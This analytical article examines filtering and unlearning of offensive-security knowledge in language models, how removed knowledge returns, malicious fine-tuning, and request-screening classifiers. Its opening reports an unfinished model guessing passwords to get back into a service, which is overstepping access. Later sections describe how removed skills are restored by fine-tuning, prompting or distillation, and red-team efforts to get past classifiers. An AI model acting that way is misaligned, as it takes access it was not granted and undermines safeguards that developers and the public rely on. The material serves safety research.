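Some attacks don't need specialized techniques. Anthropic reports that an unfinished version of Opus 5 tried guessing common passwords to get back into a service after it was accidentally logged out. A model could learn to do that from ordinary advice on choosing a better password.

Reflection's Beam is the closest thing to a real trial of the proposal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that the company curated the training data to exclude operational offensive content, such as exploit collections, malware source code and attackers' working methods. Reflection also trained the model to refuse harmful security requests. It then tested Beam on 50 of Irregular's private challenges, of which 40 tested single skills and 10 came from CyScenarioBench.

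Excluding the material evidently didn't leave Beam far behind other open models. Beam solved nine of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the single expert challenge. It solved the second-highest number of the 14 hard challenges among the models tested. Overall, it did better than every other Western open model and worse than the leading open models. Reflection judged its offensive ability to be in line with comparable open models.

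This is weak evidence about filtering, because Reflection didn't train a second Beam with the material left in. It is also unclear how much was removed. In the same report's section on pretraining filters, Reflection mentions only duplicates, personal data and "not safe for work" content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future models. It may have excluded the offensive material only from later stages of training. We would expect the same result if ordinary code and programming practice were enough for this level of ability, or if the filter had removed very little.

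### Fast feedback

A model that lacks a piece of security knowledge can often learn it by experiment. For example, it could send the repeating program a false length and see what it returns. In the Irregular challenges, Beam could issue up to 1,000 commands per attempt, and software checked whether it had found the hidden string.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* includes a contrasting case from biology, in which models had to divide a DNA sequence into pieces for later reassembly. Beam's designs passed every software check in 23 of 28 completed attempts, but Reflection notes that this doesn't establish that the pieces would fit together in a laboratory. To find out, someone would have to order materials, assemble the pieces and wait for the result.

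An invented calculation shows why the speed of feedback matters to a filter. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose an unfiltered model succeeds on 10% of attempts and filtering cuts that to 1%. To have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, the unfiltered model needs 29 attempts and the filtered one needs about 300.

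| Time per attempt | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 29 minutes | 5 hours |
| One week | 29 weeks | nearly 6 years |

The filter reduces ability tenfold in both rows. This delays an attacker who can run the target software at home by an afternoon, but it could end a laboratory project. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, so an agent that learns from each error message will need fewer attempts than the formula gives.

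The advantage of being able to retry depends on access to the target. An attacker can't rehearse freely on a company network that raises an alarm after the third failure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that results from tests where a model can read the source code don't reliably carry over to systems where it can't. Retrying also doesn't help if the filter has made success impossible rather than unlikely. Some biological design work can be checked on a computer too, so the two subjects differ in degree. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that an attacker can launch a cyberattack from a laptop, without the materials or equipment that slow down laboratory work.

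### The forecast about timing

Ben Moshe recognised that a filtered model might still acquire offensive skills. It could look the techniques up, if it was good enough at acting by itself and learning from what it read. It could also invent them, perhaps without knowing which defences people had built. It seemed that models would become dangerous for other reasons before they could do either, so filtering would buy time.

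In 2024, a GPT-4 agent tested by Fang and colleagues could already exploit most of the published flaws in the test when given their descriptions. GPT-4 had presumably trained on ordinary security text, so the experiment doesn't show whether a filtered model could have done the same. But in *Deep Ignorance*, even small filtered models could use biology abstracts in the prompt almost as well as the unfiltered model could.

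Whether models could look up a technique and use it before the other dangers arrived depends on how one dates those dangers. In July 2026, Anthropic judged the risk of significantly harmful outcomes from misaligned actions by its own models to be very low. At the same time, the UK's AI Security Institute judged Opus 5 capable of attacking small company networks with weak security. If Anthropic's assessment is right, these skills arrived before serious danger from misalignment, the reverse of the order predicted in the post.

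The forecast about invention is still untested. A model wrote a Chrome exploit using a technique that Seunghyun Lee had never seen published, which suggests that models can go beyond their training text. But as far as outsiders know, that model's training text covered all the usual techniques. A proper test would give a filtered model difficult targets and no internet access. Another commenter on the post worried that filtering would distract from AI that could learn to hack from scratch, and Ben Moshe agreed that anyone writing on the subject should make this limit of filtering clear.

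### What removal costs on a quiz

There is no filtered model to test, so measurements of how much useful ability a model loses along with its security knowledge come from models that researchers altered after pretraining. Most use WMDP-Cyber, the security section of the multiple-choice benchmark WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues used the biology section of the same benchmark.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGTAO*, tried 11 methods of removing security knowledge from Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. They also tested the model on two subjects from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. The table shows the original model and five of the methods. Guessing would score about 25% in every column.

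| Model | WMDP-Cyber | Computer security | College computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.0% | 65% | 50% |
| GA_KLR | 26.7% | 32% | 46% |
| RMU | 28.2% | 45% | 49% |
| LAT | 26.4% | 46% | 50% |
| PGU | 32.5% | 62% | 50% |
| AGTAO | 25.3% | 68% | 51% |

Scores on MMLU's college computer science subject hardly changed with any of these methods, but scores on computer security fell by 19 to 33 points with three of them. The security exam covers what a defender would study, so this is a real loss. AGTAO, the team's own method, avoided it, and PGU nearly did. Each subject has only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but a fall of 20 or more is hard to attribute to chance.

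These results partly support Ben Moshe. At least on exams, developers can lower a model's score on hazardous security questions without lowering its score on computer science, and the best method also spared ordinary security knowledge. But neither exam tests whether a model can write a secure program or repair a faulty one, so any harm to programmers is still unmeasured.

WMDP-Cyber overlaps with ordinary computing. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, had people read a sample of 128 of its questions and judged that 20 didn't test dangerous knowledge. Two of these were about which command changes a file's permissions and which program compresses files. That is about one question in six, although with a sample this small the true share could be anywhere from about a tenth to a fifth.

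This changes what counts as a good result. Their model, Gemma 2 9B, began with 58%. If it forgot everything dangerous, it should guess on 108 questions and do as well as before on the other 20:

(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 30%.

The harmless questions are also easier. If the model got all 20 right, it would score about 37%, which is what it scored after their method. A score of 25% would therefore be too low, because it would mean the model could no longer answer questions about compressing files either.

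The same formula gives a target of about 28% for Zephyr-7B, which started at 44%. AGTAO's 25.3% is only slightly below that, but a developer who treats the lowest score as the best will tend to choose a method that removes too much. A filter tuned this way would discard ordinary computing manuals.

### Why a lower score can leave the skill intact

The quiz can mislead when too much is removed, and also when a model loses points without losing any ability to attack software. For example, MITRE lists the flaw in the repeating program as CWE-130. A model that has forgotten this number will get a question about it wrong, but can still notice that a program never checks a length.

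Filters are best at removing precise facts, the kind of knowledge for which O'Brien and colleagues expected filtering to work. Catalogue numbers, product names and many quiz answers are facts of this kind, but debugging is a skill. Quizzes also require a single answer without tools, while an agent attacking a program can read the manual, try something and correct itself.

*MEQA* (2025), a framework for judging question-and-answer tests, includes two relevant criteria. A test should not reward unrelated skills, and its results should agree with other accepted measures, including success at practical tasks. The harmless questions in WMDP-Cyber count against it on the first criterion. On the second, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) warns that it is hard to write multiple-choice questions that both reflect offensive work and can't be answered from memory.

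Models can score well on security theory and still do poorly at practical attacks. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which models scored 70% to 89% on theory but only 20% to 40% in complex attack scenarios with many steps. Today's strongest models would probably do much better on the scenarios, so the size of that gap is out of date, but for the models tested, a high theory score didn't guarantee practical skill. A filter could produce the opposite, a model that fails theory tests but can still break into systems, and nobody has published a test that would detect this.

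Researchers could find out whether filtering removes a skill or only the vocabulary by giving knowledge tests and practical tests to a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one. Both kinds of test already exist. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) separates its knowledge quizzes from its hands-on challenges. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of an open programming model, uses WMDP-Cyber only as an indication of hazardous knowledge. It tests practical skill by giving the model a command line and a programming language, with 15 minutes per attempt and up to ten attempts.

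## Removing knowledge after pretraining, and how removed knowledge returns

A developer who finds too much security knowledge in a finished model can filter the data and pretrain a new one, which costs about as much as the first. Unlearning is cheaper because it only requires a little more training of the existing model. It also requires far less labelling. Filtering requires classifying every document in the corpus, whereas *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) applied standard unlearning methods with labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

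### Training a model to forget

Most unlearning methods minimise a loss with two parts:

L(θ) = L_retain(θ) + λ L_forget(θ).

θ stands for the model's weights. L_retain grows when the model gets worse on the retain set, so keeping it low protects the knowledge the developer wants to keep. L_forget shrinks as the model gets worse on the forget set, and λ sets how much the forgetting counts.

Unlearning methods differ mainly in how they measure worse performance on the forget set. Gradient difference, one of the simplest, uses the ordinary pretraining loss for both the forget and retain sets but reverses its sign on the forget set. In the invented Larkspur advisory, pretraining made "memory" more likely after "read". Gradient difference makes it less likely again, while training on the retain set keeps the model's other predictions steady.

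The reversed loss has no lower limit, because the ordinary loss rises without limit as a word's probability approaches zero. The loss on "memory" is 4.6 when its probability is 1% and 9.2 when it is 0.01%. Training can therefore keep lowering the total loss by making the forget set ever less likely, even while this damages the model's other abilities. Li and colleagues tried the reversed loss without a retain part on Zephyr-7B. The model's WMDP-Cyber score fell from 44.0% to 27.3%, but its score on the full MMLU also fell, from 58.1% to 24.7%, which is about what guessing would give.

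A method called MaxEnt avoids this by setting a definite end point for forgetting. It trains the model to give every token in its vocabulary the same probability on the forget set. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the loss on "memory" would settle at about 10.8 instead of continuing to rise. Lee and colleagues tested MaxEnt on a model with 100 million parameters that they had pretrained on equal amounts of English and Korean. The loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to 12.4, close to the value for equal probabilities, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

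RMU, published with the WMDP benchmark in 2024, changes the model's internal activity instead of its output. It pushes the activity in chosen layers towards a random direction when the model reads text from the forget set, and keeps it close to the original model's activity on the retain set. Researchers still use RMU as a standard comparison, but newer methods do less damage to the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

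### Security scores after unlearning

Li and colleagues trace much of that damage to conflicts between the two parts of the loss. An advisory about an unchecked length may be in the forget set while a secure-coding lesson about the same mistake is in the retain set. The two parts then push the weights in roughly opposite directions. Their method, AGTAO, adds a penalty when the gradients of the two parts point more than 90 degrees apart, and increases it as they become more opposed. AGTAO also searches for small changes to the model's internal activity that would bring the forgotten answer back, and trains the model to resist them.

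This method brought Zephyr-7B down to 25.3% on WMDP-Cyber without lowering its computer security score. Its overall MMLU score was 58.3%, slightly above the original model's. Unlike the unrestrained reversed loss, a group of methods called NPO preserved general knowledge, but they left the WMDP-Cyber score at 43% to 44%, so the model had forgotten almost nothing.

The overall MMLU score is a poor check for damage to a single subject. With GA_KLR, the computer security score fell by 33 points, but the overall score fell only from 58.1% to 57.6%. About 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions are on computer security, so a loss of that size lowers the overall score by about a quarter of a point. A developer who reports only the overall score could make a model much worse for defenders without noticing.

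Easley and Farquhar try to change how a model represents a request as well as how it responds. They train a classifier to recognise, from activity in the first two-thirds of the network, whether a request calls for the unwanted knowledge. They then train the middle layers to lower the classifier's score, and retrain the classifier before each new round. Afterwards, the model represents requests for unwanted and permitted knowledge in almost the same way, whereas after RMU the two remain easy to tell apart. The method barely reduced performance on a retain set of general computing questions.

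None of these results covers programming ability. Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) measured it in *UNBIND*, although their goal was to stop models from reproducing particular programs. They explain that the code a developer wants to suppress shares patterns of computation with code the model should still write, so stronger suppression can weaken programming in general. For instance, a pattern of loops and conditions in one unwanted program may occur in thousands of useful ones.

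UNBIND works while the model is running and doesn't change its weights. It detects internal activity associated with the unwanted code and shifts that activity in a direction that makes the code less likely. Shan and colleagues tested it on two 7-billion-parameter code models, with 300 unwanted pieces of Python in each test. Without UNBIND, repeated attempts recovered exact passages of at least 50 tokens from between 188 and 262 of the 300 pieces. With it, they recovered such passages from at most two. The models solved at most two fewer problems on one standard set of programming problems and at most six fewer on another.

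A company could use something similar to stop its model from reciting a popular proof-of-concept exploit. The model would presumably still understand the technique, because thousands of other pages explain it. The approach also would not work for an open-weight model, since anyone running the model can skip the extra step.

### Suppressed or gone

A model that no longer gives an answer may still have the knowledge behind it. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish three depths of removal. Behavioural suppression stops the model from giving the information in ordinary use, attenuation weakens the traces of it inside the network, and true forgetting makes the model equivalent to one that never trained on the data to be forgotten. In their survey, they find no method that achieves true forgetting, which they consider the minimum for hazardous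 knowledge.

That standard may be stricter than a developer needs, because a model could differ from a retrained one in many harmless ways and still be just as hard to teach the missing subject. Researchers therefore often run a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the altered model on the forget set and measure how quickly the ability returns.

Lee and colleagues used this test to find out whether perfect behaviour is enough. They trained one model only on English, so it never learned Korean, and another on both English and Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had completely forgotten Korean.

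They also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only model in the same way. When they fine-tuned all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the new model took about as long as the English-only one. The two models trained to imitate had the same training target and behaved alike before fine-tuning, so the difference must have come from their starting weights. They got the same result when they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

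These models were very small, but the experiment isolates the cause unusually well. A likely explanation is that fine-tuning can meet its target by changing the last steps that turn knowledge into words, without having to remove the earlier ones. Shankar and colleagues similarly argue that training with a reversed loss doesn't retrace the path by which the model learned, and that it leaves most of the underlying representations intact.

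A low WMDP-Cyber score straight after unlearning could therefore result from any of the three depths of unlearning. Someone who can download the weights can run the relearning test, while someone who can only send prompts to a company's server may never recover suppressed knowledge.

### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Unlearning is difficult partly because any document can change any weight during ordinary pretraining, which mixes security knowledge with everything else. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, directs what the model learns about an unwanted subject into a small reserved part of the network during pretraining, so that the developer can delete that part at the end.

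Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a successor called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. It divides the training text into three groups:

- On text that a classifier confidently assigns to the forget set, the whole network makes its predictions, but training changes only the reserved weights.
- On text that clearly belongs to the retain set, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
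- On all other text, training proceeds as usual and can change any weight.

After pretraining, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The main advantage of this method is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

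Once the labelled examples have stored knowledge of Spanish in the reserved weights, unlabelled Spanish text also mostly changes those weights. Researchers call this absorption. It worked better in larger models, though the largest tested had only 64 million parameters.

The team also tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any level of general ability, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also kept some of the medicine and chemistry that the strict filter removed. Training with SGTM took about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

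The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn biology. The strictly filtered model needed the same amount, the weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and a model treated with RMU needed only 13 million. Some of SGTM's resistance to relearning may come from the model being slightly less capable in general. In the later stages of relearning, it recovered at a similar pace to a weakly filtered model whose training was stopped at the same level of general ability.

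GRAM, the method that Roland and colleagues compared with filtering, extends the idea to several subjects at once. In their main experiment, each of its four removable modules was a tenth as wide as the part of the network it supplemented. A developer could switch each module on or off independently, so one training run produced 16 versions of the model. Filtering took five runs to produce five of those versions. With a small amount of fine-tuning, knowledge of the removed subjects returned about as slowly in GRAM as in the filtered models. The fine-tuning restored most of the lost knowledge in a model treated with MaxEnt.

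A company could serve the full model to vetted security teams and a reduced version to everyone else. But Roland and colleagues warn that there may be no way to cleanly separate an unwanted ability from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily. In their experiment, they also trained the "cybersecurity" module on papers about networking and operating systems, subjects that many ordinary programmers need to understand.

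Some text, such as the patch for the repeating program, teaches programmers and attackers the same lesson, so it belongs in neither the security module nor the shared part. Absorption could make things worse, because unlabelled pages about debugging resemble security text and might end up in the module that the developer deletes. Neither team tested this. The tests of both GRAM and SGTM measured only how well models predicted text. Roland and colleagues don't know whether post-training would blur the separation.

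### Distilling a fresh model

Lee and colleagues' imitation experiment also suggests a way to make unlearning last. Distillation trains a new model, the student, to match the probabilities that an existing model, the teacher, gives to each next token. If the student starts from random weights, it can learn only from the teacher's outputs. When the teacher has suppressed its Korean, the student learns the teacher's English but not the Korean still stored in the teacher's weights.

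The researchers tried distillation after three kinds of unlearning: gradient difference, MaxEnt and RMU. The students always relearned the removed knowledge more slowly than their teachers, and some were almost as slow as a model trained on filtered data. Results depended on how good the teacher was. In the arithmetic test, the model was meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. It originally answered about 87% of both kinds of problem correctly. After MaxEnt, it scored 80% on the problems it was meant to keep and 1.3% on those it was meant to lose. After RMU, it scored 62% and 6.8%, and distillation was less successful.

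Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. Instead of starting with random weights, it damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β *N*,

where *N* is random noise and β sets its size. With α at 0, nothing changes, and with α at 1, none of the original model remains. More damage makes relearning slower but repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computation.

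UNDO worked less well for cybersecurity. The team applied it to Gemma 2 2B, Google's small open-weight model, and then tried to restore the lost knowledge with several kinds of fine-tuning. On WMDP-Cyber, UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to this fine-tuning. But the model's MMLU score fell by about 5 points on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general knowledge. With α at 0.25, the repaired model scored 49% on MMLU, down from 55% originally. At 0.6, the setting that had worked well for Korean and arithmetic, it scored 25%, so the repair had failed.

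Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training. They repaired the model with 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the number Google used to pretrain it, whereas the earlier tests had needed 20% to 35% of the pretraining data. A large developer could afford much more training. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so unlearning first would add little to their costs. It is unknown whether the resulting model would still be good at programming.

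### More training on security text

The most direct way to restore missing knowledge is to train the model on it again. Foundation-Sec-8B, which Kassianik and colleagues at the networking company Cisco released in 2025, gives an idea of how much a modest body of security text adds. They started with Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained it further on 5.1 billion tokens. They collected the text by crawling the web, then used a classifier and other filters to reduce 4 tebibytes of raw pages to 25 gibibytes of clean text.

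The table compares the result with the original model and with a version of Llama almost nine times as large.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on threat intelligence | 62.3% | 66.2% | 67.8% |
| Matching known flaws to weakness types | 63.0% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| CyberMetric (general security questions) | 84.8% | 84.8% | 91.8% |
| SecBench (knowledge and reasoning) | 73.5% | 72.3% | 83.2% |

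The largest gain was in matching catalogue entries to MITRE's weakness types, where the small model slightly outscored the large one. This narrow skill depends on knowing the catalogues, and the team had deliberately kept catalogue pages that ordinary filters discard. The extra text made almost no difference on the two broader tests. The model's MMLU score fell by 2.4 points.

A filtered model would probably gain more from the same text than Llama did, because Llama had presumably already trained on a good deal of security text. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models recovered much of their missing knowledge after fine-tuning on a collection of biology papers, and the corpus that Kassianik and colleagues used was about 17 times as large.

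The tests also don't measure the ability to attack anything. The comparison included WhiteRabbitNeo, another model built on Llama 3.1 8B and tuned for offensive security. It scored within about half a point of the original Llama on all four tests. Either the tuning taught it very little, or the tests don't measure what it learned.

Foundation-Sec-8B shows that the text a security filter would remove is easy to find again. Most security text is on the open web, and one corporate team gathered billions of tokens of it with a crawler and a small classifier. In biology, by contrast, the effort of reassembling a good collection of dangerous text may deter some people.

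### What the protein models add

Maiwald and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, measured the cost of recovery directly in the protein experiment described earlier, which they published in October 2026. Removing viral proteins did selective damage, but further training reversed it for less than $80.

By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, restoring the 3-billion-parameter model took at most about 0.4% of the computation used to pretrain it. The restored models were slightly worse on non-viral proteins than before, but the decline was at most about a tenth of the improvement on viral ones.

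The filter's effect was also very uneven. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the loss of ability in the largest model trained with one of the broad filters. The same model predicted the effects of mutations in the influenza family almost as well as an unfiltered model. An average over the forget set can therefore make a filter look effective when it has barely affected the most important part. A security filter could likewise lower the average score by removing product names and catalogue numbers while leaving knowledge of common classes of flaw intact.

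Some of the missing ability came back without any of the removed data. Fine-tuning the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins raised its score on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. An unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. If language models behave similarly, training on permitted programming tasks could restore part of a security skill that filtering had removed.

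There are good reasons not to apply the numbers to language models. Biologists had already labelled which proteins come from viruses, but nobody has labelled the web for security knowledge. Removing only some virus families had little effect on the models' predictions for the others, so predictions for each family seem to depend mostly on that family's data. Classes of software flaw share much more with one another and with ordinary code. A protein model also can't use an explanation given in a prompt, as a language model can. The researchers trained each model only once, using a single design that was already relatively weak on viruses.

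The more general finding, that a selective filter can still be easy to reverse if the removed data is public, carries over better because most security text is public. Recovery required more resources in the larger protein models, but no one has tested whether this would become a serious obstacle for a language model hundreds of times larger still.

### Practice instead of text

An attacker with the weights can also train a model through practice. OpenAI tested this before it released its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and security, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. For security, they trained it as an agent to solve CTF challenges.

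The resulting model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" level in both fields. According to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed that the larger gpt-oss model had not reached that level, even with OpenAI's own training methods. The finding contributed to the decision to release the model.

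OpenAI was judging its own product, but the test was demanding because OpenAI had more expertise and computing power than most attackers. The test measured how much training could improve one model in 2025, not how fast a removed skill returns. Such assessments go out of date as base models and training methods improve. An attacker today could start from a much stronger open-weight model and might get past a level that gpt-oss couldn't reach.

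### The prompt and other models

Knowledge can also return without any change to the weights, as it did when O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models biology abstracts to read. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have this weakness too. Security work routinely involves looking things up. An agent that patches servers has to read new advisories, because the flaws they describe may be more recent than its training data. If the developer blocks that access, the agent becomes much less useful to defenders.

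A safeguard that makes a model worse at using supplied information, like the one O'Brien and colleagues tested, would presumably also make a defender's model worse at understanding an advisory.

Another model's outputs can restore the knowledge more permanently. Distillation does not pass on a suppressed ability only because the teacher no longer displays it. If the teacher still uses the ability, the student can learn it from the outputs. The models in the *Cyber-Zero* experiment got better at CTF challenges this way.

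This could happen by accident if a developer carefully filtered the web pages and then added programming exercises written by a model trained on unfiltered data. A filter would also have to cover synthetic data and everything the developer adds during post-training.

An attacker with access to a more capable model may not need to restore the removed knowledge. They can ask the more capable model for the missing step and give the answer to the filtered model, or use the more capable model for the whole job. The protection that removal provides therefore depends partly on which other models are available, which a single developer cannot control.

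## Whether to filter security text, and what developers do instead

Much of the disagreement about filtering is between people thinking about open-weight models, for which other safeguards offer little protection, and people thinking about hosted models, which a company runs on its own servers. A company that can screen users' requests gains less from filtering, but filtering could weaken its model just as much.

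### How precise a filter can be

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained why the company had decided against filtering training data as its defence against chemical and biological weapons. Wei granted that filtering's main attraction is that nobody can trick a model into revealing knowledge it lacks, or get that knowledge by stealing the weights. But when Anthropic removed only text directly about such weapons, its models lost little of their ability. Removing enough text to reduce that ability substantially would probably have meant losing a very broad range of chemistry and biology, making the models much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models get better at doing their own research. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen requests, because it can update them when someone finds a new way around them.

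A researcher who helped write *Deep Ignorance* replied that Wei's account was useful but left out most of the details needed to judge it. Wei hadn't said how much neighbouring knowledge the filtered models lost, whether the filter was a simple word list or had several stages, or whether the tests were quizzes or practical tasks. What a developer replaces the removed documents with also matters. In the researcher's own experiments, extra text on general biology made up for most of the damage to harmless knowledge. The researcher thought that too little was still publicly known about filtering to tell how precise a filter can be.

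To avoid the trade-off, the same researcher suggested that a developer could pretrain one model on filtered text for more than 99% of users, then train a copy on the removed text for registered specialists. This suits biology, where few people need the dangerous part of the subject, better than security, where the secure-coding objection applies to anyone who uses the general model to write software.

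Another participant argued that even a perfect filter would be redundant. The model could still search the web for the missing knowledge, so the developer would need to monitor it or train it not to misuse what it finds, and a developer who could do that reliably wouldn't need the filter. The argument is strong only if the monitoring rarely fails. When a harmful request gets past a classifier, a model that lacks the knowledge is still less helpful, at least until the user supplies what is missing. Filtering a hosted model's training data therefore adds a modest second layer of defence. The argument doesn't apply to a downloaded model, which nobody monitors.

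Wei did not rule out filtering for subjects with little legitimate use. Most security text is a poor candidate by that standard because it has many legitimate uses, though text on elaborate exploitation techniques may be an exception.

### What developers report removing

Developers that name a subject they filter usually name weapons, as in Anthropic's published experiment. OpenAI reports in its gpt-oss model card that it filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous biology knowledge. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic mentions cleaning and filtering the training data but names no subject.

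Reflection is the exception. It reports excluding offensive security material from Beam's training data, though perhaps only from the later stages. Other companies may filter security text without announcing it, but they would have an obvious reason to announce it, because governments and customers keep asking what they are doing about cyberattacks.

### The censorship objection

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, object that censors can also use the tools developers build to make models safe. A classifier can find text about a massacre as easily as text about weapons. The paper cites a newspaper investigation that found Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" text from their training data and keep lists of keywords that conflict with "core socialist values".

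A censor can also influence models that other people train. Ball and Hackemann cite research in which Western models, without their developers intending it, gave censored answers when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government had already shaped much of the available text.

The paper rates pretraining filters as the hardest of these tools to misuse, since a censor would need access to the training process and a great deal of computing power. However, filters also have the deepest effects on a model, while controls on a finished model are more superficial but take few resources and are easy to change. A developer who uses classifiers instead of filters therefore still faces the objection. The main difference is that users can see a refusal and look for the information elsewhere, whereas a model trained without text about an event may give no sign that anything is missing.

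Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop. They call for competition between models, better auditing and public education, and they count a use as misuse only if it violates human rights or benefits a few powerful actors at users' expense. Removing exploit collections to prevent break-ins would rarely fit that definition, but removing research on flaws in a government's surveillance software because that government demanded it clearly would. The government could say the removal was for national security. Outsiders could tell the two cases apart only if developers published what their filters remove.

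### Who pays for a filter

A developer that filters security text weakens only its own model, and attackers can use a competitor's instead. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli of Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers, make this argument about refusals in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (2026). Their example is a port scanner, a program that finds which network services a machine exposes. If a model refuses to explain how one works, a programmer loses help and an attacker turns to a more permissive model. They also report, without giving figures, that the people who ask AI models for security help are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders.

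Like refusals, filtering security text out of pretraining data can deny help to customers with a good reason to ask, and filtering is harder to reverse. A company can lift a refusal for such a customer, but it can't quickly teach the model what it never learned.

Commercial pressure pushes developers in the same direction. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (September 2026) described both companies as trying to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. Anthropic let Opus 5 search for flaws to help coding customers write more secure code. That reason is both commercial and defensive, so outsiders can't tell which consideration mattered more.

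OpenAI argues in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) that there is limited time to give defenders advanced AI before strong offensive abilities become widely available. If so, giving them a model that knows little about security would waste some of that time. The argument depends on defenders using the head start to fix their systems, which takes longer than finding the flaws.

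However, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies copy one another's responsible practices because job candidates, and sometimes customers, favour companies that have them. Published safety methods can spread in the same way. Filtering could too, but developers have published too little about its benefits and drawbacks for others to copy it with confidence. Customers also seem less likely to reward a company for a model that is worse at securing their code.

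### Screening requests

The largest companies have put most of their effort into controlling what users can do with a model's knowledge. Anthropic screens requests to Opus 5 in two stages. First, a simple classifier called a probe checks all traffic by examining the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a conversation. The probe sends whatever it flags to a second classifier, a separate language model trained for the task. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation.

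The two stages divide the work as they do in a filter for training data, but mistakes matter less because each one affects a single conversation. Anthropic can also retrain the classifiers without pretraining the model again. The company trained them on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because these could allow abuse on a large scale.

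On a July 2026 help page, Anthropic divided what it blocks into two categories. "Prohibited use" covers activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. "High-risk dual use" covers work that defenders also do, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive tools. Approved users can have the restrictions on dual-use work lifted, but not those on prohibited work.

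Searching for vulnerabilities is harder to classify. A company that writes a program has its source code, while an outsider who wants to break into a commercial product usually has only the compiled version. Anthropic therefore allows everyone to search source code with Opus 5 but blocks searches of compiled programs by default, though it acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for them.

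The distinction works better for commercial software than for open-source software. Anyone can download the source code of FreeBSD or FFmpeg, so an attacker can use the permitted kind of search on them as easily as a maintainer can. For open-source software, Anthropic relies on its other blocks, which cover penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and writing exploits. It is also betting that maintainers will find and fix more flaws than attackers will use.

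Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, and its tests showed that they caught nearly the same share of harmful requests. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes by default to the weaker Opus 4.8, so users often still get an answer.

Anthropic doesn't expect the classifiers to be perfectly robust. One outside firm spent about 100 hours trying to get past them and completed one of the test tasks, using a method that Anthropic thought was unlikely to work on other tasks. A second firm spent about 16 hours and completed none, and a third firm's automated attacker made 150 attempts per task and failed. These results are encouraging, but determined criminals can spend longer than these firms did.

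### Vetted access

The same request can be legitimate from a hospital's security team and criminal from someone else. Filtering the training text can't separate these cases, but a company can check who its users are. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026, relaxes the safeguards for people and organisations that pass such a check.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | User limit |
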